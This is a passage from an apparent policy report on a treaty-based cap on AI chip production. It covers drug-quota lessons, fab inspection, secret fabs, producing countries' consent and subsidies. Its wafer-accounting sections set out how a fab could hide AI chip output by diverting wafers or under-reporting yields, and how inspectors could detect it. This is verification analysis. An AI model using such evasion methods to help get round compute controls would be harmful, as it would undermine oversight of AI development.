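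The DEA also bases its ceilings heavily on past sales, which the ceilings limit. Suppose that 5% of every quota expires unused and the DEA sets the next quota at the amount sold. A quota of 100 would fall to 77 in five years, even if patients' needs stayed the same. Shortages can also spread from one drug to another. When Adderall ran short, doctors switched patients to methylphenidate and lisdexamfetamine. The DEA had assumed steady demand when it set the quotas for those drugs, and both ran short too.

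The DEA has raised some quotas, but late in the year. In October 2025 it raised that year's limit for d-amphetamine, the main ingredient of Adderall, from 21.2 million to 26.5 million grams, according to Filter's *DEA Raises Adderall Production Quotas for the First Time*. On 10 November 2026 it adjusted the 2026 quotas for methylphenidate, hydromorphone and two forms of amphetamine. PolicyRisk's *DEA Boosts Amphetamine Quotas* describes this as an increase. Manufacturers had seven weeks left in the year to use it.

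The DEA denies that its quotas cause shortages, but the evidence fits the economists' narrower claim that the quota system makes ordinary disruptions last longer. When manufacturers blamed late decisions, an official replied that drugs without quotas run short too, as Pain News Network's *DEA Missed Deadline for Opioid Production Quotas. Will It Worsen Shortages?* reports. He was right, and Brookings agrees that thin profits discourage makers of generic drugs from keeping spare capacity. But late quotas can still do harm even though shortages have other causes.

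Chip regulators could avoid several of these problems by issuing the whole year's quota before the year begins, calculating it from a formula in the treaty instead of recent sales, and letting companies carry over a small amount of unused quota. A large carry-over would be risky because a company could save up quota for a sudden burst of production.

Regulators should also set as few binding quotas as possible. Wosińska and Graham recommend that the DEA collect information through reports instead of adding a quota for each distinction it wants to track. If wafers, dies, HBM and packages all had separate quotas, a mistake in one could leave a company with parts it was not allowed to use. The DEA had this problem in 2025, when manufacturers reported a shortage of the active ingredient lisdexamfetamine. According to an order in the Federal Register (2025), the DEA also had to review the quota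 for d-amphetamine, because lisdexamfetamine is made from it.

Drug quotas are supposed to meet all legitimate demand, while a strict chip cap would deliberately leave some unmet, so buyers would have no spare supply to cover a regulator's mistakes. Brookings' *Bound by quota* (2026) also points out that most drug diversion happens after production, in prescribing, dispensing and use, and chips can likewise be diverted after they are sold.

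### Following a wafer through the accounts

Inspectors would check a fab much as an auditor checks a warehouse. Over any period, these two sides should be equal:

wafers started = wafers finished + wafers scrapped + increase in unfinished wafers

Any difference is material that the fab cannot account for. Suppose a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month for AI dies, slightly more than the whole world needed in 2026, and 1% of them, or 6,000 a year, go missing. If each wafer holds 60 dies and 70% of them work (a more cautious yield than the 80% used earlier), the missing wafers contain 252,000 working dies, enough for 126,000 two-die packages. As Blackwell chips, these would equal about 315,000 H100s and could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about three months.

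The table shows what the cheater would need at each stage, with eight HBM stacks in each package and 15 packages on each packaging wafer.

| Item | Declared for the year | Needed for hidden output |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 594,000 | 6,000 |
| Working logic dies | 24.9 million | 252,000 |
| HBM stacks | 99.8 million | 1.0 million |
| Packaging wafers | 832,000 | 8,400 |
| Finished packages | 12.5 million | 126,000 |

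The missing wafers would be hardest to notice inside the logic fab. If production takes six months, the fab holds about 300,000 unfinished wafers at a time, and a 1% counting error would hide 3,000 of them. HBM stacks are much easier to count, because memory makers sell them as finished goods worth hundreds of dollars each. If the three memory makers had shipped a million more stacks than the declared packages contained, inspectors would ask where the extra stacks had gone. The packaging plants would also have bought 126,000 more substrates (the small circuit boards on which the packages sit) than their declared output required.

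A cheater would therefore have to falsify all three sets of records. Each company could still claim to have lost 1% of its parts to breakage, so inspectors would also have to see the broken parts.

A fab could also cheat by reporting working dies as scrap, even if every wafer were accounted for. The 600,000 wafers hold 36 million dies. If the fab declared a yield of 69% when the true figure was 70%, it could hide 360,000 working dies, enough for 180,000 packages. Yields naturally vary by more than this, so the declared figure would not look suspicious.

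The remedy is to make the fab keep its failed dies until inspectors release them. After sawing, machines pick the good dies off a sheet of film and leave the bad ones behind, so each sheet is a physical record of its wafer. In this example, about 3.2% of the dies that the fab listed as failures would be missing. If inspectors asked to see 100 of the listed dies, chosen at random, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. They would also have to test the dies they saw, in case some were working dies that the fab planned to use later.

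### How ready are the methods?

Scher and Thiergart list about a hundred ways to verify AI agreements, several of which apply to chip factories. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates a shorter list. In both papers, a "high" rating means no major technical obstacle remains.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
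| Registering plants | High, under a year | Not rated |
| Inspecting fabs | High, under a year | Medium |
| Recording every transfer of parts | Medium, 1–3 years | Not rated |
| Tracking or restricting equipment and materials | Medium, 1–3 years | Medium |
| Watching for new or secret fabs | High, under a year | High |
| Confirming that a fab has shut down | Not rated | High |
| Checking control mechanisms built into chips | Medium, 1–4 years | Low |

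Scher and Thiergart call their ratings quick estimates and assume political will on the scale of the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Barnett and colleagues' rating of "medium" for inspections seems more realistic for a production cap, since nobody has tried to audit a fab's yield without the operator's consent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes inspections as usable now, but labour-intensive and impossible to run continuously. Permanent teams could largely solve that problem because there are so few plants. Thirty inspectors at each of 40 logic, memory and packaging plants would total 1,200 people.

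Barnett and colleagues also outline a complete moratorium on new AI chips, which they say rival states could verify "with ease". That is true for plants that close, because satellite images and electricity records would show that they were idle. A factory that switched from AI chips to phone processors would look the same from outside, so it would still need inspectors. Governments could, however, confirm remotely that most advanced packaging lines had closed.

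### Monitoring the gates of missile plants

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how much inspectors can learn without entering a factory. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For up to 13 years, the United States could station inspectors outside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and the Soviet Union could do the same at Magna in Utah. Inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some, but they could not enter the plant. Votkinsk was still making a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, part of which closely resembled the banned SS-20, so inspectors there had to tell a legal product from an illegal one, as they would at a fab that made both phone and AI chips.

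Chips are far easier to smuggle past a gate than missiles. The 6,000 missing wafers would fit in one lorry, even in standard carriers. Guards would have to search parcels and staff as well as weigh vehicles. Gate monitoring would work better for large equipment, since a fab could hardly bring in a 165-ton EUV machine unnoticed. It could therefore help governments enforce a limit on a fab's capacity, but they would still need to check its output inside the plant.

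### What would the companies refuse to show?

Inspectors mostly need to know how many wafers enter and leave a factory, which design each wafer carries, how many dies pass and fail testing, and which HBM stacks go into which packages. They don't need the settings of TSMC's machines, the chemistry of its processes or the full layout of a customer's circuits, and TSMC would almost certainly refuse to provide these.

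Yield is harder to keep secret, because anyone who knows how many wafers went in and how many good dies came out can calculate it. A competitor could use it to estimate TSMC's costs and see which processes were having problems. Customers would object most to revealing unreleased designs and order volumes. An investor who saw Nvidia's orders, for example, could estimate its sales fairly accurately months in advance. During a global chip shortage in 2021, the US Commerce Department asked chip companies about their inventories and customers, and TSMC replied without giving any customer-specific information. TSMC would probably resist even more if some of the inspectors came from China, whose chipmakers are trying to catch up with it.

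Governments could limit the number of people who see this information. Foundries already know much about their customers' designs, so a foundry could calculate the figures the regulator needs and let a few cleared experts check a sample. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group from each country examine designs under strict security. The technical body could publish only national totals. The MIRI draft allows more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive data centres, and a treaty could treat fabs the same way.

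The fab could also keep its detailed records on site and each month give inspectors a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that changes if anyone alters the records. Inspectors could later ask for the records of a few random batches and check that the fab had not rewritten them. This would keep most of the data private, but it would not show whether the original entries were true, so inspectors would still have to look at the wafers.

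There is some precedent for companies and states accepting such intrusions. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that negotiators of nuclear agreements also faced pressure to protect commercial secrets, but states still let inspectors work close to sensitive information. However, manufacturing knowledge is TSMC's main advantage over its competitors, which is less true of most nuclear power companies. Koopmanschap and Barten did not analyze legal and commercial barriers, but they warn that these may limit verification sooner than technology does.

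### Could a country build a secret fab?

A small secret fab would need only one EUV lithography machine, which on the assumptions used earlier could handle about 52,000 advanced logic wafers a year, almost nine times the 6,000 in the example. But ASML knows where it has delivered every machine, and the fab would have to maintain its machine without the company's help. It would also need many other machines for depositing, etching, cleaning and measuring layers, along with very pure water and a large cleanroom. An EUV machine uses more than a megawatt of electricity, and the whole plant might use 10 to 20 megawatts.

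Satellites might be able to spot a plant of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts by their cooling equipment, and a fab also needs large cooling and ventilation systems. Electricity records would be less conclusive, because smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw a steady load.

The owner would have to recruit hundreds of experienced engineers without their former colleagues noticing, and then find a million HBM stacks and a packaging line. Scher and Thiergart consider a secret supply chain very difficult to build. They think governments could track the relevant specialists, and that whistleblower programmes might be enough to expose such a chain. A country could avoid the best-tracked equipment by taking the slower DUV route.

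Baker found that an early nuclear inspection system, designed mainly to check declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The weapons programmes behind those facilities all ended or were discovered before they produced a weapon, but Iraq came close. To guard against the same failure with chips, inspectors could compare equipment makers' sales with the machines found in registered fabs.

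If dangerous AI systems came to need less computing power, a smaller and simpler secret fab would be enough to make the chips for them, but Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden data centres would become a problem sooner. A data centre with enough chips for a violation would be smaller and harder to find than the fab that made them.

They argue that tracking would still work because inspectors follow each chip individually. This is convincing for finished packages but less so for wafers, which inspectors have to follow through months of production with some margin of error. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 4,000 Blackwell packages, or 190 wafers. The example fab starts that many in less than three hours, so a government that wanted a small secret cluster would find it much easier to divert wafers from a licensed fab than to build a hidden fab. To rule this out, inspectors would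 have to account for all but 0.03% of the fab's yearly wafers.

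## Would the producing countries consent?

The governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would probably accept a production cap only if it protected their share of the industry, and Taiwan would also want protection from China. All four have accepted some American limits on sales to China, often late and with exceptions, but none has offered to cut production for all customers. The United States could reduce output without their agreement, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but it could not easily inspect factories in Taiwan or South Korea if those governments objected.

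### What each country has at stake

| Country | Part in making AI chips | Weight of the wider industry | Part that depends on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Logic dies, packaging, servers | Chips were about 35% of exports in 2024 | A high-teens percentage of TSMC's 2025 revenue |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | ASML's 2025 sales equalled nearly 3% of GDP | Hard to separate, since the machines print every kind of chip |
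| South Korea | HBM | Chips were about 24% of exports in 2025 | HBM was perhaps 4% of exports |
| Japan | Wafers, chemicals, production and test machines | Chipmaking machines were about 4% of exports in 2024 | Small for finished chips, larger for tools |

The Korean HBM figure is a rough estimate based on Micron's estimate of about $35 billion for the world HBM market in 2025 and a Korean share of nearly 80%.

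Taiwan has the most to lose. Its exports grew by 35% in 2025, mostly because of the AI servers that Taiwanese companies assemble. In January 2026, TSMC told investors that it expected revenue from AI accelerators to grow by more than 50% a year until 2029, which would take it to about $125 billion. If a cap froze output at the 2026 level and prices stayed the same, that revenue would stay near $35 billion. The $90 billion difference equals about a tenth of Taiwan's GDP, although TSMC could replace some of it by making other chips.

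Taiwan does restrict exports. In 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to the list of companies that Taiwanese firms need a licence to supply. Officials also said TSMC's plants abroad could use only processes two generations behind its best ones at home. But when the US Commerce Secretary proposed that year that each country make half of the chips America needs, Taiwan's vice-premier said Taiwan would not agree. A quota would be a similar demand from more governments.

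For the Netherlands, whether the cap covers chips or the machines that make them matters more than its size. ASML is the country's most valuable listed company (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). AI chips use only a small part of the capacity of its existing machines, so a cap on finished chips might cost it little at first. A freeze on machine sales would cost far more. At 2025 prices, the forecast growth in yearly EUV sales from 2025 to 2028 is worth about €15 billion. The Dutch government accepts that some machines are too sensitive to sell to China, but it insists on writing the rules itself.

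South Korea's memory makers could move wafers from HBM to ordinary memory, so they would lose less than TSMC. But dividing the quotas between them would be awkward. A quota based on recent sales would suit SK Hynix but not Samsung, which is trying to win back lost market share. South Korea has mostly responded to American controls by asking for exemptions, because Samsung and SK Hynix both own large memory fabs in China. The US government gave those fabs open-ended permission to import American tools in 2023, then withdrew it in 2025 and replaced it with yearly approvals. It has also restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024, including HBM made in South Korea.

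Japan makes very few AI dies, so a freeze would do it little harm today. But Rapidus, a state-backed company, plans to start mass-producing two-nanometre chips in 2027, and a quota based on past output would give Rapidus nothing. Japan also sells many of the machines that coat, etch and clean wafers, and China accounted for about 40% of sales at Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese toolmaker, in the year to March 2025. Since 2023 Japanese companies have needed licences to export 23 kinds of advanced tool. The rules do not mention China, which made them easier to defend to the Chinese government.

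### Taiwan's security and its missing treaty status

Many Taiwanese believe that chipmaking helps to deter a Chinese attack, an idea known as the "silicon shield". An attack that stopped TSMC's fabs would hurt China, whose factories put Taiwanese chips into phones, cars and computers. It would also hurt the United States and Japan, which gives them a reason to defend the island. Nobody can measure how much this deters China, which claimed Taiwan long before TSMC existed. American export controls have weakened the argument that an attack would hurt China, because they cut China off from TSMC's best chips.

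A cap would not necessarily weaken the protection Taiwan gets from the world's dependence on its chips. Most of that dependence is on chips unrelated to AI, and quotas proportional to current output would preserve Taiwan's share of AI chips too. TSMC's expansion in Arizona is gradually reducing that share anyway. Taiwan would therefore have good reason to ask for a quota that belongs to its territory. If the quota belonged to TSMC, the American government could press the company to fill it in Arizona and leave the Taiwanese lines idle.

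Taiwan's legal status would prevent it from simply signing a treaty. It is not a member of the United Nations, only about a dozen states recognise it, and China regards it as a province. Scher and colleagues suggest following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most states not to acquire nuclear weapons, but it has repeatedly said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit its nuclear plants under a trilateral agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency. Taiwan could likewise declare that it will follow a chip agreement and admit inspectors to its fabs.

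The nuclear precedent shows that inspectors can work in Taiwan without anyone settling its political status. Much also depended on American pressure. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist passed evidence of a secret weapons programme to the CIA, the US government made Taiwan end the programme and close a research reactor. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it relied on the United States for reactor fuel and weapons.

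A chip cap would restrict Taiwan much more than nuclear safeguards did, because the safeguards let it generate as much electricity as it liked, while a cap would limit its most important industry. Inspections would also be governed differently, since the MIRI draft gives China a veto over the technical body that runs them. Taiwan would be opening its fabs to a system that China helps to direct, and as a non-party it would have no claim to a seat.

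### The 2023 deal on chip tools

The closest test of consent so far concerned chipmaking tools, not chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced tools to China, but the Dutch company ASML and its Japanese competitors could still sell theirs. International Intrigue's *The Netherlands and Japan join the US to curb semiconductor tech sales* reports that the American, Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to close this gap on 27 January 2023. They did not formally announce the deal. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, almost 11 months after the American controls.

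The Dutch rules covered only ASML's newer immersion DUV machines, not older models that can still make seven-nanometre chips with multi-patterning. ASML could keep shipping some of the newer machines until the end of 2023 under licences it already held, and it continued to service machines in China. The US government claimed authority over some of the older models in October 2023, and the Dutch government took over the licensing a year later.

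Chinese chipmakers used the time to buy machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024. Part of the rise came from a backlog of orders for older machines that the controls never covered, but fear of later restrictions probably contributed. Buyers would also have an incentive to buy early if governments announced a production cap long before enforcing it.

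### How American law reaches foreign factories

The US government had a strong negotiating position in 2023 because it can restrict some foreign goods without anyone's consent. Under its foreign direct product rule, the maker of certain foreign goods needs an American licence to ship them, even if they have never been in the United States. The rule covers a product if a company made it directly from listed American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was made using that technology. The product must also be going to a destination or buyer that the rule names.

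Almost every advanced chip meets the first condition, because fabs use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and chip designers use American software. When the US government applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, which had provided about 14% of its revenue the year before. A company that ignored the rule would risk heavy fines and the loss of American machines, parts and software.

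The rule also works as a threat. When the US government extended it to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with adequate controls of their own, but not Taiwan or South Korea.

As written, the rule could not enforce a worldwide cap. It controls where goods go, not how many a factory makes, and most AI chips from Taiwan end up with American buyers. The US government could refuse export licences above a fixed total, but it would need a separate law to limit what American companies buy for use in the United States.

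### The MATCH Act and Pax Silica

In April 2026, American lawmakers from both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The bill targets immersion DUV machines, including support for machines already in China (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access*, 2026).

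The Dutch foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). ASML's finance chief argued that the limits would make Chinese companies develop their own tools faster. The company also has a direct interest, since China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

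The objections have led to one concession. Under the latest text of the MATCH Act, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, whereas an earlier version banned the work outright. Faisal (2026) reported on 4 December in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last senator whose approval they needed had agreed the day before. The defence bill is not yet law.

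The same governments cooperate more willingly in Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. Japan and South Korea were among the seven founding signatories, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The Dutch trade minister signed in June, the same week he lobbied in Washington against the MATCH Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*, Taiwan had been invited and had taken part in summit sessions but had not signed by then, and the declaration is not binding.

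Pax Silica includes most of the governments a cap would need, but its purpose is nearly the opposite, since one of its aims is to expand production in trusted countries. In November 2026, ten members, including Japan and South Korea, signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) does not list the Netherlands or Taiwan among the ten. The declaration only sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

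### Proposals for an allied chip agreement

Some researchers would turn these loose arrangements into a formal club. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) models one on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would agree on safety standards for AI, share its benefits with other countries and prevent dangerous systems from spreading. They would use their control of the chip supply chain to hold other countries to these terms.

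Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a similar "Secure Chips Agreement" in stages. Members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners, which would require reports from as few as six companies. They would then add audits and on-chip security features. Finally, they would refuse to supply large quantities of chips to any state that had not passed international checks on its AI regulation.

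Belfield thinks the producing states cooperate with today's export controls because they share American worries about China and value their alliance with the United States. He expects them to gain another motive as they regulate AI at home, since they would not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercuts their own rules. Buyers would join to keep their access to chips, because a stockpile goes out of date within a few years.

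Producers would give up much less under these proposals than under a cap. Members could make as many chips as they liked and would lose only sales to countries that failed the checks. A club might still make a cap easier to adopt later, because a government that had accepted chip registries and audits would already have agreed to much of the inspection that quotas need.

Under both proposals, it is hard to decide which countries to admit. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation* warns that excluded states might develop their own chips and form a rival bloc. It recommends inviting countries that could become technologically independent, even if they do not share the members' outlook. Belfield considers an agreement without China more likely, but concedes that importers such as Saudi Arabia might resent a system that allows only some states to have advanced chips.

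### What could win consent?

A guaranteed quota would probably matter most to South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies already lead their markets. It would protect those companies from new competitors for as long as the cap lasted. Japan, by contrast, would want part of the cap reserved for newcomers such as Rapidus, which would leave less for other producers.

Compensation could cover some of the rest. The $90 billion a year that TSMC might forgo by 2029 is large for Taiwan but less than a tenth of what companies now spend a year on AI infrastructure. Higher chip prices might make up part of that loss without any public money. ASML would need separate help if governments limited its sales, because it would not share in those higher prices. Current American offers are much smaller. Pax Silica members get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, but foreign companies seem unable to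 join the American export packages. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes this as a weakness.

Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join the Executive Council, the governing body in the MIRI draft. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan fit that description. But each new member would gain a veto over the size of the cap, which is why Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the number of decision-makers small. Producers could instead have a binding vote only on their own quotas.

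Security guarantees matter more to Taiwan than to the other three countries, which have defence treaties with the United States. Taiwan has had none since 1980. A firm American promise to defend the island might persuade Taiwan to accept a cap, but it would make China much less likely to sign. A Chinese promise not to attack would be easier to fit into the same agreement, though Taiwan would have little reason to trust it.

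### Could Washington and Beijing impose a cap?

Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states. It would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose economic sanctions on those that refused to join. This is plausible for countries that only buy chips, but producers have more bargaining power, as the Dutch showed when they helped soften a bill that had strong support in both American parties.

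The United States and China could cut output without the producing countries' consent. Nearly all of TSMC's orders for AI chips come from American companies. If the US government limited how many chips these companies could order and China did the same to Huawei, TSMC would at first have few other buyers for AI chips. Designers elsewhere, such as MediaTek in Taiwan or Rebellions in South Korea, might eventually use the spare capacity, but the US government could then extend the foreign direct product rule to their chips.

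It could not watch the factories in this way. Inspectors would need daily help from a fab's staff, and a resentful government could obstruct them without openly refusing. The US government could threaten to cut off TSMC's American machines and software, but if it carried out the threat, the world would lose phone and laptop processors as well.

Reluctant producing countries could also delay a cap. If they took 11 months, as the Dutch did with the tool controls, factories running at the 2026 rate would produce more than 27 million H100-equivalents in the meantime.

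## Can governments cap output while subsidising factories?

Governments could cap AI chips and still subsidise chip factories, but they would have to stop judging the subsidies by how much the factories produce. Most public money so far has gone to factories that could switch to other chips under a cap. The newest programmes are harder to reconcile with a cap because they favour packaging, fast memory and AI processors, which it would restrict most.

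### Where the public money goes

The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories and $13.2 billion for research, according to The Asia Business Daily. The Biden administration hoped the United States would make about a fifth of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030. The Act also created a tax credit, now worth 35% of the cost of a new plant, which may cost far more than the grants. Private projects announced since the Act total more than $825 billion, according to a Korean news report, *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026). If half of that qualified at the current rate, the credit would cost about $144 billion.

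Companies can claim the credit only for plants they begin building by 31 December 2026. In November, senators from Texas and Arizona, where Samsung and TSMC have fabs, introduced a bill to extend it for five years. *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that letting the credit expire is the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising the AI build-out. Expiry would be a much weaker measure than a cap, since plants already under construction would keep the credit and companies could build later ones in other countries.

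The Trump administration has also taken shares in companies in return for subsidies. It received 10% of Intel for about $11 billion (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). In July 2026 it offered seven smaller companies $874 million for minority stakes.

The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 was meant to help double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. Europe still makes less than 10%. Companies and governments have committed €52 billion to factories under the Act, but Intel scrapped its planned €30 billion fab in Magdeburg. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement, Chips Act 2.0, which Parliament and the member states still have to approve. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the highest priority to a leading-edge plant for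 AI chips and other semiconductors, with pilot production between 2030 and 2033. TechInsights' *Chips Act 2.0* (2026) describes a €30 billion foundry and a goal of €120 billion in investment by 2035. The Commission has not set a budget, and a French official quoted by the news service Science|Business wants proof that Europe has enough demand for such a foundry.

Japan is concentrating its money on Rapidus. heise online's *Japan invests another 4 billion US dollars in chip startup Rapidus* puts the planned state support at about $16 billion. Part of this is share capital, which the industry ministry wants to raise to 650 billion yen by fiscal 2029, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). Rapidus needs this capital in order to borrow about 2 trillion yen from banks (권, *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토*, 2026).

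South Korea relies more on tax relief. Large chipmakers can deduct 20% of their plant investment from their tax bills, and a law of January 2026 lets the state help supply chip clusters with power, water and roads. Foley & Lardner's *Seoul Bets Big* (2026) reports a plan for four new memory fabs and a packaging hub, for which companies have promised about 800 trillion won ($518 billion). The government also profits from high output. Connor's *South Korea plans future fund fueled by chip boom* (2026) reports that it will put windfall tax revenue from chips into a fund for industrial projects and young people.

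China subsidises chipmaking mainly through a state investment fund known as the Big Fund. Its three phases have a combined registered capital of more than 620 billion yuan (about $86 billion), according to DQ India's *Shanghai IC Fund III reportedly expands 11-fold to RMB 6bn*. The third phase, which began in 2024, accounts for more than half of that. Cities also run their own funds.

The table separates these programmes by the kind of chip they support. The American grants are those awarded by January 2025.

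| | Leading-edge logic | Memory and advanced packaging | Older kinds of chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $19 billion in grants to Intel, TSMC and Samsung | About $6 billion in grants to Micron | Over $3 billion in grants to GlobalFoundries and Texas Instruments |
| European Union | A proposed foundry, with no budget yet | Proposed plants, with no budget yet | Most of the €52 billion, which includes private money |
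| Japan | About $16 billion planned for Rapidus | Grants for Micron's plant in Hiroshima | Grants for TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto |
| South Korea | Tax credits for Samsung's foundry | Tax credits for Samsung and SK Hynix, the main beneficiaries | Little |
| China | Investments in SMIC, which also makes older chips | Stakes in the memory makers CXMT and YMTC | Much of the first two phases |

Only the first two columns matter much for a cap on AI chips. Governments could keep paying for chips that control car engines or power supplies without adding to the supply of AI chips. The research awards in Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) are an example.

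### What an idle fab costs

A leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars, and its owner has to spend most of that before selling a single wafer. The cost of each wafer therefore depends heavily on how many the fab makes:

cost per wafer = yearly fixed cost ÷ wafers made in the year + materials per wafer

Suppose a fab can make 25,000 wafers a month and costs $20 billion, which its owner writes off over five years. Staff, maintenance and the cleanroom cost another $1 billion a year, however busy the fab is. Materials cost $3,000 a wafer, and each finished wafer sells for $30,000. These figures are illustrative. Tom's Hardware reports, though, that Rapidus plans to reach 25,000 wafers a month within a year of starting production, and is counting on that volume to lower its cost per wafer.

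| | 90% use | 50% use |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 270,000 | 150,000 |
| Cost per wafer | $21,500 | $36,300 |
| Yearly profit or loss | $2.3 billion profit | $0.95 billion loss |
| The same with a 35% tax credit | $3.7 billion profit | $0.45 billion profit |

The fab would break even at about 62% use, or 44% with the government's $7 billion credit. At half use, the credit would turn the owner's loss into a return of only 3.5% a year on the other $13 billion. At 90% use, the return would be 28%. No company would build the fab expecting to run it at half use, so a government that subsidised construction and then imposed a strict cap would have paid for a plant that nobody wanted to expand or replace.

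The damage would fall mostly on new fabs, because they have lenders to repay. Rapidus would still owe its banks 2 trillion yen if a cap left it without orders. Once a fab's owner has written off the building and machines, a wafer costs only about $9,700 at half capacity, and the fab stays very profitable. Idling a new fab wastes no more real resources than idling an old one, because the construction money has already been spent on both.

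A cap at the 2026 level of output would take orders away from plants now under construction, which are the ones governments are subsidising. It would not idle any production line already making AI chips. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) cites a forecast that world chip sales will grow by 90% in 2026, so existing plants have plenty of work.

### More countries with a fab to protect

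Subsidies also increase the number of governments that would have to agree to a cap. If current plans succeed, Japan will start making two-nanometre logic chips in 2027 and the European Union could follow in the early 2030s. A cap would then need their agreement as well as that of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Fortune (2024) also lists India among the countries that have pledged billions for domestic chipmaking.

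A single new fab could make a large share of the world's AI chips, because AI dies need so few wafers. Producing the world's AI chips in 2026 would take about 42,000 logic wafers a month if they were all Blackwells. Rapidus's 25,000 wafers a month could supply 60% of those chips if the company matched TSMC's yield and could get enough HBM and packaging. Inspectors could not treat a fab of that size as a minor producer, and its government could demand a large quota or threaten to stay out of the agreement.

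Public ownership would make the bargaining harder. A government that owns part of a chipmaker loses money when it agrees to a small quota for that company, and voters can see the loss. The shares also give the American government little control, since the July agreements describe its stakes as non-controlling.

Production in more countries has one advantage for a cap. American inspectors would need no treaty to enter a fab in Arizona, and a quota there would not raise the problem of Taiwan's legal status. But this helps only if the new fabs replace production in Taiwan, because otherwise inspectors have to cover both places.

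### Capping only AI chips

The simplest way to reconcile the two policies is to leave the rest of a fab's output uncapped. In the example above, a fab that lost its AI orders could return to 90% use by making phone and server processors, if it could find customers. Memory makers could likewise switch from HBM to ordinary memory. The subsidy would still secure a domestic supply of chips, which was the original purpose of the American and European programmes.

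The argument that governments can do both becomes less convincing as fabs are built for AI. Science|Business reports that AI-related components are expected to account for 70% of the growth in the world chip market over the next four years. If that forecast is right, a cap would remove most of the growth the planned fabs are meant to serve, and those fabs could fill their capacity with other chips only by taking work from existing plants.

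The newest subsidies are also more specific to AI. *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes a shift in American funding from foundries towards packaging, memory and optical links. Of the $874 million offered in July, up to $245 million would go to Kepler for a new kind of AI memory and up to $140 million to Multibeam for equipment that helps stack and connect chips. Cytera welcomes the change because it strengthens the United States at bottlenecks in AI computing.

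China is doing much the same. *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (TrendForce, 2026) reports that the fund's third phase has moved away from older fabs towards packaging, equipment and AI processors. The fund has invested 450 million yuan in a company that makes machines for stacking HBM. Plants like these have few other uses, so governments that want to keep the option of a cap would do better to subsidise ordinary logic and memory fabs.

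### Moving production without adding to it

Governments could also keep the world total fixed and use subsidies only to change where companies make the chips. A country could pay for a new AI packaging line if the owner closed a line of equal capacity elsewhere and transferred that line's quota to the new one. The subsidy would make the country's supply more secure without raising world output.

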